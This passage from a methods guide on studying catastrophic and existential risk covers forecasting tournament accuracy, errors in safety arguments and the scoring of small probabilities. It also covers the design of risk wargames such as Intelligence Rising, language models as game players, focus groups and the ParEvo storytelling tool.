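Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex subjects and would have preferred calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. If so, the tournament had the opposite problem to a Delphi panel whose members conform, and it can't show whether participants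 would still disagree after a better discussion.

The expert group was also unusual. A reader of the full report noted that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, and suggested that the experts who stayed were more open than most to strange ideas. Another reader pointed out that 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long taken existential risk seriously. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks, so part of each estimate may reflect a general outlook rather than knowledge of that risk.

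### How accurate the forecasters have been so far

Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters had nearly the same overall accuracy. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

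The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. They were no help in anticipating surprises, several of which occurred in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

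The four AI outcomes are only weak evidence for trusting the experts on AI risk. Multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but all four depended on the same progress in AI models. They are therefore closer to one surprise than to four, and one surprise of this size favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Experts were also further off than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

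The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks, so readers can't yet use the accuracy record to choose between extinction estimates of 6% and 1%. Another batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

The institute's current expert panel shortens this wait for AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as a three-year project in which computer scientists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers and economists make monthly forecasts about benchmarks, jobs and scientific discoveries. Repeated surveys can show when opinion shifts and which event came just before, whereas the 2022 tournament covered four months. The panel will also produce a much longer record of accuracy. But that record will be about AI progress, and people who agree on how fast AI will improve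 can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can produce numbers far smaller than most panellists would write down. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recalls a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number is only as good as the argument behind it, which may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

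P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a million, that the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

This is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the report's figure. About 91% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would hardly change the answer. The correction matters much less for ordinary probabilities. If the report had said 10%, the same doubts would lower it only to 9.9%.

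A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical publishing which implies that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers don't merit retraction. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

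Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds, so that a reviewer can look for each. The theory may be inadequate, the model may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics.

Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that critics feared could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They also examine the safety case for an earlier collider at Brookhaven in the United States, where one worry was "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. One analysis put that risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, partly on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying planets or stars. But the analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000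 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk estimate.

In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the Brookhaven safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that humanity's own survival is. They corrected for this and still arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion held.

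That outcome illustrates why choosing P(X | not A) is the hardest part of using the formula. A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so someone who discovers a flaw should go back to whatever she would have believed without the argument, and for many subjects that is very uncertain. In the example above, raising P(X | not A) from one in a thousand to one in ten would raise the total from 1.1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

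Critics could object that the true risk might equally be lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also address the worry that their reasoning would forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two risks cancel. The formula also doesn't make every small probability suspect. For example, lottery organisers can trust odds of less than one in a million because they know how the draw works.

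A second argument helps if it could fail only for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. If shared assumptions raise that chance to 0.5%, the total falls only to about 6 in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation, checking whether the model predicts the right number of smaller disasters, and assigning a red team to argue that the danger is real.

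The formula applies differently to a panel, because a panellist's probability is supposed to include her doubts about her own reasoning already, whereas a calculated one leaves them out. She may have forgotten to include them, so an organiser who receives an answer of 1 in 100,000 should ask how likely her main reason is to be wrong, and what probability she would give if it were.

### Why scoring hardly helps

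Forecasters usually improve, or lose their reputation, when people compare their predictions with what happened. This works well for probabilities like 30%. When the probabilities are very small, two forecasters' estimates can differ tenfold and both remain consistent with events for centuries.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and none of the events happens. The first had given each non-event a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.99, so each one favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. To favour her by 20 to 1, the series needs *n* non-events, where

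(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ = 20

*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 331

With one question a year, this would take more than three centuries. Telling a probability of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 would take about 33,000 non-events. The events also have to be independent, but successive years without a nuclear war are not, because the same treaties, leaders and weapons carry over.

Even 331 questions might not produce a clear result. If the 0.1% forecaster is right, there is a 28% chance that at least one event happens, and each event that happens favours her rival by 10 to 1.

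Common scoring rules can give very different small probabilities almost the same score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. After a non-event, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. A forecast of 30% on an ordinary event that doesn't happen scores 0.09, about 900 times the difference between those two scores. Forecasters who want a good average score will therefore spend their time on ordinary questions. A logarithmic score separates small probabilities better, but there are still too few events to check the forecasts against.

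Researchers can score long-range forecasts when the events are more common. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear proliferation, but had to wait until 2022 for all the outcomes. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders, so even expertise shown over a quarter-century on one subject may not carry over to a neighbouring one.

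### Substitutes for waiting

Researchers have three main ways to learn something sooner. The first is to ask a conditional question, namely how likely a catastrophe is if some nearer event happens. In a study that Longterm Wiki summarises, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how AI might affect the risk of epidemics. The median expert thought certain AI milestones would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Safeguards, including the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the risk back down to almost 0.3%.

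Knowing about a fivefold increase in risk, and a way to prevent most of it, is more useful to a government than knowing the total risk alone. Conditional answers also let researchers check whether a panellist's estimates are consistent. If she gives a milestone a 30% chance, and puts the risk at 2% with it and 0.1% without it, her overall risk should be 0.67%. If she has said 3%, she needs to revise at least one of her estimates.

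But nobody can observe both branches. Once the milestones arrive, nobody can measure the risk without them, and the 1.5% is still too small to score quickly. Favouring 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1 would take about 247 independent years without such an epidemic. The condition may also be a sign of higher risk instead of a cause. A forecaster might expect more danger in a world with powerful AI because she thinks such a world would also have careless governments. Delaying the AI then wouldn't remove all of the extra risk.

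Early-warning questions resolve soon, and their answers should change people's estimates. One question in the tournament, for instance, was how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* explains that the institute also looked for "crux" questions, whose answers would give forecasters more information about 2030 or even 2100. The institute has since developed a method called conditional trees for generating informative questions.

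Events on which the two sides disagree are hard to find. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI disagreed about extinction but largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If the worried group gives an indicator a 60% chance and the sceptics give it 50%, its occurrence favours the worried group by only 1.2 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take 17 such indicators, all independent and all occurring. That is far fewer than 331 non-events, but a forecaster can be right about every indicator and still be wrong about what they lead to.

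The third substitute is to score people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose this for questions that are hard to score in the ordinary way. If two panels work separately and each tries to predict the other's median, each has a reason to look for evidence and arguments the other will find convincing. The score is available within days, even for a question about 2100.

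Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another panel's estimates rewards agreement, and a panel can agree on something false. A virologist with good private evidence for a risk of 10% would score best by predicting 1% if she knows that the other panel will say 1%. In the tournament, participants who predicted others' views well gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement in general, or only a better sense of what their colleagues believed.

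A related technique is to ask what a future panel will decide. The institute's AI panel was asked how likely it was that, in 2030, panellists would most often choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. The answer can differ from the probability of rapid progress because the future panel could be mistaken. This badly distorts small probabilities. If a forecaster gives an outcome a 0.1% chance and thinks the panel has a 2% chance of being wrong whether or not it happens, she should put the chance that the panel says it happened at about 2.1%, which is 21 times her estimate for the outcome itself.

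Organisers can limit the damage by asking each panellist for her own probability before asking her to predict the other panel's answer, and by paying only for the prediction. They should publish both numbers and ask anyone whose two numbers differ widely to explain why, since she may know something the others have missed.

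## Designing and running a game

A panellist who estimates the risk of an engineered pandemic has to guess, among other things, how governments would respond. In a game, people playing those governments make the decisions one at a time while other players react. Researchers can learn both from designing the game and from watching people play it.

Researchers who design a game have to be specific. A scenario writer can write that governments fail to contain an outbreak, but a game designer has to decide which governments can act, what money, vaccines and information each one has, and how much a border closure would slow the disease. These decisions are claims about the world, and an expert who reads the rules can dispute them one by one. Undheim lists creating a board game, rather than playing one, among the Stanford study's methods. Counting the design as a method is defensible if other people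 can read the rules, but the rules don't seem to be public.

Playing the game shows the designers what they left out. The makers of Intelligence Rising, the game about rival AI developers, added a rule for computing power because a participant asked for one. They had also tried teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it directly, and found that these teams had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome.

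### Board games, tabletop exercises and live exercises

| | Board game with fixed rules | Tabletop exercise | Live exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Long to design and test, then cheap to play for a few hours | A skilled facilitator for two hours to a day | Months of planning and a large staff |
| Repeatability | High, since every group follows the same rules | Moderate, since facilitators judge differently | Low |
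| Freedom of action | Only the moves in the rules | Anything the facilitator can judge | Almost anything, including mistakes in carrying out a decision |
| Best use | Comparing two conditions | Finding unexpected responses | Testing whether people and equipment cope |

ClimateWorks and Forum for the Future's *Shocks to the System* (2023) is a print-at-home board game. Players draw from a shuffled deck of shocks and track their shared risk by dropping ice cubes into a glass of water that starts three-quarters full. The game has two decks, and groups that choose the same one face the same set of shocks under the same rules, so their results are fairly easy to compare. But players can't respond to a shock in a way the designers didn't foresee.

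In a tabletop exercise, a player can propose to bribe a rival's engineer, and the facilitator decides whether it works. Organisers can still repeat such open-ended exercises if they keep them short. For RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, researchers ran 26 two-hour games between April 2025 and May 2026 on economic and social crises caused by AI. The games usually had 10 to 16 players, and the researchers standardised the notes. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and benefits could help them. These players were reasoning about a crisis and recommending responses, so their warnings are closer to survey answers than to decisions with consequences.

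A companion report from RAND also covers 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026. Both reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, so some games may appear in both, and the combined total may be less than 52.

Repeating a game with different groups only helps if the groups differ in a planned way. Common Dreams' *Experts Who War-Gamed Ocean Current System Collapse* describes an exercise about the collapse of the Atlantic current that keeps Europe mild. Security experts played in Washington, while humanitarians and policymakers played in Helsinki, London, Reykjavik and Vienna. If the Washington group had reacted differently, nobody could have told whether the players' profession or their country was the cause.

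### The design steps

A designer should first decide what the game is for. Elizabeth Bartels, who reviewed policy games in 2020, distinguishes four purposes: drawing out how experts think a problem works, comparing decisions under different conditions, finding new options, and judging players' decisions against a standard. Many games about catastrophe are instead meant to teach. *The Cascades Game Handbook* (Adamczak and Jarzabek, 2023) presents its game about cascading climate impacts as an educational tool. A teacher can reasonably make disasters more frequent so that students meet several in one afternoon, but a researcher who borrows the game would have to remove that exaggeration.

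The other steps are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a team wants to know how governments would respond to an engineered pathogen.

The players could take the roles of the government where the outbreak starts, a neighbouring government, the World Health Organization, a vaccine manufacturer, and the laboratory that may have caused the leak. Each needs its own goals, and at least one needs information that the others lack, or there will be little to negotiate. *A four phase serious games approach in the PARATUS project* describes four games about disaster risk. Their designers first mapped what stakeholders needed in the places they were studying, then turned real chains of impacts into scenarios and roles.

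Each turn could represent two weeks. Players should commit to their moves at the same time, because a government that moves last knows more than it would in reality. The designers should also hide which turn is last, since players who know the game is about to end can break promises without facing the consequences.

Players' resources could be money, vaccine doses, hospital beds and public trust, which would cover most decisions. Time is scarce too, so each player might get only two actions per turn. With unlimited actions, a minister could close the borders, fund a vaccine and reassure the public all at once, and the researchers wouldn't learn which she would do first.

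A game might use a deck of cards for random events such as a mutation, a false rumour or a factory fire. Researchers who want to compare groups should shuffle the deck once and give every group the same order. Otherwise a group may do badly only because it drew the mutation early.

A table of results is enough to adjudicate simple actions. For others, the facilitator can decide alone or leave the decision to a "white cell", a group that only referees. In a matrix game, a player proposes an action and argues that it would work, the others argue that it wouldn't, and the strength of the arguments sets the odds of a dice roll. *Alternative Futures* (2023), a three-hour matrix game from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes a facilitator's script that begins with the welcome. Scripts make games more alike, but they can't cover a surprising move. The referee should therefore write down the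 odds and the reason for them before rolling, and a second referee should later judge a sample of the same moves without seeing the first referee's odds.

For each move, the log should record what the player knew, the options they considered, the action, the odds, the roll and the result. Two people can then code the logs separately, for example by marking every broken promise, and report how often they agreed.

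In the debrief, the players explain their decisions while they still remember them, and their discussion can itself be a source of data. The facilitator should ask each player privately which moves they made only to win, because a promise broken for that reason is weak evidence about what a real minister would do.

### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) explains the rules of Intelligence Rising and what its facilitators learned from it. Four teams play the United States government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together.

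Each team can take two policy actions of almost any kind per turn. The team also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. In the online version, the tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by acting in complex environments. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and uses these scores to decide whether actions succeed. A team can keep either its policy actions or its research secret.

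New technologies bring "concerns", such as unemployment or disinformation, which players can try to reduce. The technology at the top of the technology tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that builds it rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and if any system is unsafe, the game ends badly.

That last rule affects the endings a lot, because several teams often build such AI in the final turn. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe. The world then survives 70% of the time with one system but only 34% of the time with three (0.7³), however sensibly the players behaved earlier. The calculation treats the rolls as independent, but real developers might share safety research or make the same mistake.

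The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours per game. Most had 8 to 12 players. Its data are the reflections of three senior facilitators, not coded records of play. The facilitators had filled in forms after only 17 of the games. Each facilitator reread their own forms and listed answers to three broad questions, and the three then grouped the answers in a discussion. Claims about what happened "in most games" are therefore based on the facilitators' memory and can't be checked by recounting the games.

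The three acknowledge that they also helped design the game, exchanged lessons throughout the four years, and co-wrote the paper. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, led their discussion and also led the survey of 272 AI experts. A team comparing the two studies should note his role in both.

The facilitators recall frequent espionage, companies siding with their own governments, and losing teams attacking the leader before it could finish its AI. Disruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed AI but didn't stop it. Some of the other patterns may owe as much to the rules as to the players:

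| Recurring pattern | How the game could have helped produce it |
|---|---|
| Companies develop AI faster than governments can regulate it | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| The US government finds it harder than China's to take over a company | Facilitators required extra checks for American attempts, to represent Congress and the courts |
| Global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | Unresolved concerns and hostile acts lower the score |
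| At least one team usually breaks an agreement to slow AI or develop it jointly | The facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it wants to defect |

The game can't confirm these assumptions, because the designers built them into it. They may well be correct, since American companies, for instance, can sue their government, and Chinese companies have less chance of winning if they sue theirs. The facilitators' comments on the pace of AI are a good example of evidence from outside the game. In 2019 the facilitators made AI advance faster than they expected, to challenge the players and to keep world politics familiar throughout the game. They later found that this pace was closer to reality than their estimates.

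In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. Many players worked on AI risk or were training to, so one would expect them to be more cautious than average. But a team that delays on the final turn gives up its last chance to win, and after several hours many players will also want to see what happens. A version with a hidden ending and no winner could test whether either motive explains the result.

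### Why a win rate is not a probability

The share of the 43 games that ended well depends partly on the probabilities the designers chose, so it is not a reliable estimate of humanity's chances. In the pathogen game, suppose the players have three turns to contain the outbreak and the designers give each attempt a 40% chance of success. All three attempts fail 0.6³, or 22%, of the time, so the players win 78% of games. If the designers had chosen 60% instead, the players would win 94%. Playing the game a thousand times would measure the win rate very precisely, but would not make it a better estimate of what happens in a real outbreak.

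The players aren't a sample of real decision-makers. All five conference games of Intelligence Rising took place at effective altruism gatherings, and most of the in-person games were in Britain. Players from Europe and North America generally portrayed China's government as careful about AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that players who role-play confidently do so accurately, and observed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

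There are also usually too few games to estimate probabilities precisely. If 30 of 43 games ended in conflict, the rate would be 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even an event that never occurs in 43 games could have a true rate of up to 7% among similar players under the same rules. A team can reasonably report that a pathway occurred, describe the decisions that led to it, and ask a Delphi panel how likely each decision would be in reality.

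### The Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative announced a live exercise in which seven hours would represent seven days of crisis. It would have produced only one run. In the scenario, runaway AI, a severe pandemic, climate collapse, a world war and a stock market crash occur within days of each other in 2040. The 25 participants would work in teams on subjects such as health, logistics, engineering and the media, with red teams opposing blue teams.

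The organisers planned to make the conditions uncomfortable. Participants would not be allowed to leave once the exercise started, and would hand in their mobile phones because the scenario assumed that the phone network was down. They would get field rations and a few sleeping mats to simulate shift work. Prerecorded news broadcasts would announce developments, and the teams would respond in briefings, separate meetings and moderated discussions.

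It isn't clear whether the exercise took place, because no report of it seems to be public. The organisers had promised a live stream, which would normally leave some trace, so the exercise probably didn't happen in the form they announced, though a smaller or private version could have.

The design would have suited a study of how a team copes with five catastrophes at once, but it would have been much less useful for studying how one catastrophe leads to another, because the organisers had already decided that all five would happen. A pandemic might lead to war through months of shortages and accusations, which players can't act out in a crisis that lasts a week.

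The exercise also took a lot of time to produce a single result. Twenty-five people for seven hours is 175 person-hours, enough for seven two-hour tabletop games with 12 players each. A designer could use six of those games to check whether the decisions in the first were typical. Long exercises are still better for studying fatigue, confusion and broken equipment, and emergency planners run them for such reasons. *The challenge of mass casualty incident response simulation exercise design and creation* (Weinstein, Bortolin and Lamine, 2023) used a modified Delphi survey to study how to design them.

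### Experimental wargames

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running two versions of a game many times and comparing the results. Reddie and Goldblum did this in *Evidence of the unthinkable* (2023) to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have more limited or specialised effects than ordinary ones. Some strategists fear that countries would use such weapons more readily. History can't show whether they are right, because only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, and no other country had any at the time (Popular Science, *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*).

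The game SIGNAL has fixed rules and invented countries, so that players don't fall back on stereotypes about real ones. In each round, players first make threats or offers, then act, then work out the results. Lakkaraju and Reddie explain that few actions depend on chance and no referee judges the moves. The board version takes two to four hours, and the online version takes 60 to 90 minutes. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the partners in the project, published the online game's manual so that others could replicate it.

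The researchers compared 210 games in which players had only high-yield nuclear weapons with 216 in which they also had tailored ones. Players used nuclear weapons slightly more often when tailored ones were available, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The finding held when the researchers left out the last round, when players have the least to lose. Intelligence Rising needs the same check, but it can't be done without coded records.

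The result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. If players used nuclear weapons in about half of the games, the two versions would have to differ by about 9 or 10 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. If the same people played several times, the difference would have to be even larger.

An experiment like this is more trustworthy than a win rate because many of the designers' errors affect both versions of the game. If the rules make all players too aggressive, for example, both rates of nuclear use will be too high, but the difference between them may still be about right. The difference will be wrong, though, if the error is in the rule being tested, such as when the designers make a tailored weapon do too much or too little damage.

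In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie argues that players give truer answers than survey respondents because they can win or lose. This is a good reason to expect players to think harder, but they face no real consequences for destroying an invented country. Reddie (2024) also asks whether to recruit elite or ordinary players. Online games usually attract people who enjoy them, so a study could test this by giving both groups the same game.

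An experiment with the pathogen game might test whether a duty to report leaks within three days helps players contain the outbreak. If the duty raised the containment rate from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 95 games with the duty and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five players per game, they would need about 950 people, which is feasible for a short online game but not for an afternoon session with government ministers.

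### Role-play as a way of forecasting decisions

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tested whether role-players make the same decisions as the people they represent. He took real conflicts whose outcomes he knew, such as pay disputes, and had some participants act out the parties' interactions. Others read the same descriptions and predicted the decision. In Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, the results for eight conflicts were:

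| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Acting out the conflict | 105 | 62% |
| Predictions by game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Predictions by students using their own judgement | 357 | 32% |

*Role Play Works* notes that the role-players in his earlier test were university students, so people without special expertise can apparently be useful players. The students seem to have learned something from interacting that game theorists couldn't work out from the description. *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary on that test, argues that biases in its design favoured the game theorists, so role-play's true advantage may be greater.

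The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts about the same conflict aren't independent. If one dispute suits role-play, all the groups that act it out will do well. The effective sample is therefore closer to eight conflicts than to 105 forecasts. Role-play also takes more people, since each forecast needs a whole group. In the earlier test, 933 people produced 158 role-play forecasts, whereas 290 people working without role-play produced 207.

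Existential risk is harder to study with role-play. According to *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change, which fits a nuclear standoff better than decades of slow climate damage. Participants in the earlier test also chose from a list of possible decisions, but a government facing a new kind of pandemic has no such list.

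Errors also accumulate over a series of decisions. If a pathway to nuclear war contained four decisions and role-players got each one right 62% of the time, independently, they would get the whole series right only 15% of the time. A team will therefore learn more from a game about one important decision, such as whether to report a leak, than from a game that runs from the leak to the end of civilisation.

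### Language models as players

Language models could make it affordable to run hundreds of games, but the results would be useful only if the models play as people do. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' responses broadly agreed with the experts' but differed on individual actions and could be more aggressive. The results also depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it chose a team's move directly or first simulated a discussion among the players.

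The simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. This is a serious weakness in a game about catastrophe, where a reckless leader or a stubborn adviser might decide the outcome. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in that study and may play such characters better. Before relying on them, a team should check this by having people and models play the same game.

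Models can also act as referees. In Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?*, a player describes a game about a zombie outbreak in which an AI judged the moves. He had played it before with a human referee. An AI referee can judge the same move a hundred times, which would show how much the outcome depends on variation in its rulings. But players may learn to word their moves to get better rulings from the model, so human referees should judge a sample of them too.

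For now, models are most useful for testing a game before people play it. A designer can have them play the pathogen game a few hundred times overnight to find out whether the vaccine manufacturer always runs out of money in the second turn, or whether closing the borders beats every other move. The designer can fix these faults in the rules whether or not the models behave like people.

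## Holding focus groups and participatory storytelling exercises

A game log may show that the player acting as health minister closed the border, but not why she did it or what harm she thought the closure would do. A Delphi rating of "severe" also leaves out the reasoning behind it. In a focus group, participants have to explain such judgements to each other, and one person's reason often reminds another of something she wouldn't have written on a questionnaire.

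Discussion can also raise harms that experts left out. Virologists and economists who study an engineered pandemic may count deaths and lost output. A care worker might add that months of quarantine would cut people with dementia off from everyone they recognise. People who would live through the pandemic can also say how they weigh its outcomes, such as whether they would accept two years of closed schools to halve the number of deaths.

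A focus group can't show how common any of these views is. If six of eight participants say they would refuse a new vaccine, the team can't conclude that 75% of a wider population would, because it didn't choose the participants at random and later speakers had heard the earlier answers. The team should report the participants' reasons and use a survey to estimate how common each view is.

### Running the groups

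The team should recruit people whose reasons it doesn't yet know. For the engineered pathogen, these might be laboratory technicians, nurses, parents and people who live near a high-security laboratory. An open invitation would again attract mostly worried people, so it is better to recruit through employers, unions and local associations, and to pay people for their time.

Nurses will speak more freely about their hospital's failures if no manager is present, and most people will defer to a virologist. Separate groups are therefore safer when participants differ in status. Mixed groups show how people answer each other's objections. A team can hold separate groups first and then invite a few people from each to a mixed one.

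Five or six questions are enough for a focus group, which usually has six to eight members and lasts about 90 minutes. After ten minutes of introductions, eight people have at most ten minutes each, so ten questions would leave each person at most one minute per question.

The rarer the concerns a team wants to hear about, the more groups it needs. If one person in ten holds a concern, a random group of eight has a 57% chance of including someone who holds it, and four such groups have a 97% chance. If only half of those who hold it speak up, the chance of hearing it in four groups is 81%. In a 2017 analysis of 40 focus groups on health, Greg Guest and colleagues found that two or three groups revealed more than 80% of the themes. Their participants came from one population, so a team that studies both nurses and parents needs several groups of each.

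The question guide should begin with an open question, such as "What could go badly wrong here in the next 50 years?" The moderator should hand out a scenario only after this discussion, because people who have just read about a laboratory leak will talk about laboratory leaks. The team should mark this point in the transcript so that they can separate the concerns people brought with them from those the scenario suggested. The moderator can then ask about reasons and trade-offs, and should finish by asking what everyone has missed.

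A few confident speakers can take over a group. To limit this, participants can write down their answers before anyone speaks, and the moderator can ask who sees the matter differently. An assistant should note who is talking, since voices are hard to tell apart on an audio recording. If two of eight participants do most of the talking, the researchers should report this. The person who wrote the scenarios should not moderate, because they may find criticism hard to hear.

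The subject can distress people. Before they agree to take part, the team should tell them that the discussion will cover mass death and that they can leave without giving a reason. The moderator should leave time at the end to talk about prevention and give everyone someone to contact afterwards. The team can promise to keep the recording confidential, but not that other participants will keep the discussion private. If biologists take part, the moderator should stop anyone from describing how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

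Two people should then code the transcripts separately, marking each passage that expresses a given theme. Suppose they look for distrust of government in 200 passages. Both mark 30, each marks another 10 that the other doesn't, and both leave 150 unmarked. They agree on 90% of passages, but since each marked 20%, they would have agreed on 68% by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

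(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

This is reasonable agreement, but the coders may have disagreed on the 20 passages because they understand "distrust" differently. They should discuss these passages and tighten the definition.

The team can stop holding focus groups once they no longer produce new themes. If five groups of nurses add 14, 6, 3, 1 and 0 new themes, a sixth would probably add little. If the team then holds groups with parents, it has to start the count again.

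### The Stanford session

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative planned its three-hour session of discussion and play for survey respondents who volunteered. In-person groups would play the customised board game, and online groups would play a simulated version.

Pairing a focus group with a game can help quiet participants contribute, since they may find it easier to explain a move they have just made than to give an opinion about extinction. It also lets researchers compare what people say with what they do. For example, someone who argues for open borders may close her own during the game.

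But each half of the session can influence the other. If people play first, a deck with many pandemic cards will make pandemics seem important in the discussion. If they talk first, they may play in a way that fits what they have just said in public. The online and in-person groups would differ in both the game and the setting, so nobody could tell which had caused a difference in their results. Two hours of play would also leave eight people less than eight minutes each to talk.

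The invitation doesn't specify whether the discussion or the game would come first. The researchers could randomly assign some groups to talk first and others to play first. They would identify participants' own concerns only from the groups that talked first, and learn from the others how the game changes the conversation. Some groups should also consist of people who, unlike the survey respondents, have never seen the five scenarios.

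### ParEvo

In a storytelling exercise, participants invent the scenarios themselves instead of reacting to an analyst's. ParEvo is a web application for this, which the evaluation consultant Rick Davies designed in 2019. Davies, Hobson and colleagues (2023), in *ParEvo*, explain how it works:

1. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph.
2. Each participant, alone and anonymously, adds a paragraph about what happened next.
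3. Everyone sees all the new paragraphs, and each participant chooses one to continue.
4. They repeat this for several rounds. A paragraph that nobody continues becomes extinct, and one that several people continue splits into branches.
5. Participants judge the storylines that survive, for instance by picking the most and least likely.

Each participant can write one paragraph per round, so nobody can dominate by talking. Participants also don't have to agree on a single future, as they might have to in a workshop.

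The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, tested ParEvo on its own staff in June 2021 and then ran two full exercises.

| | Governing biological research | The science of global risk |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2021 | Spring 2022 |
| Participants | 11 internationally recognised experts | 10 mainly early-career researchers |
| Rounds | 8 | 8 |
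| Paragraphs written | 80 of a possible 88 | 77 of a possible 80 |
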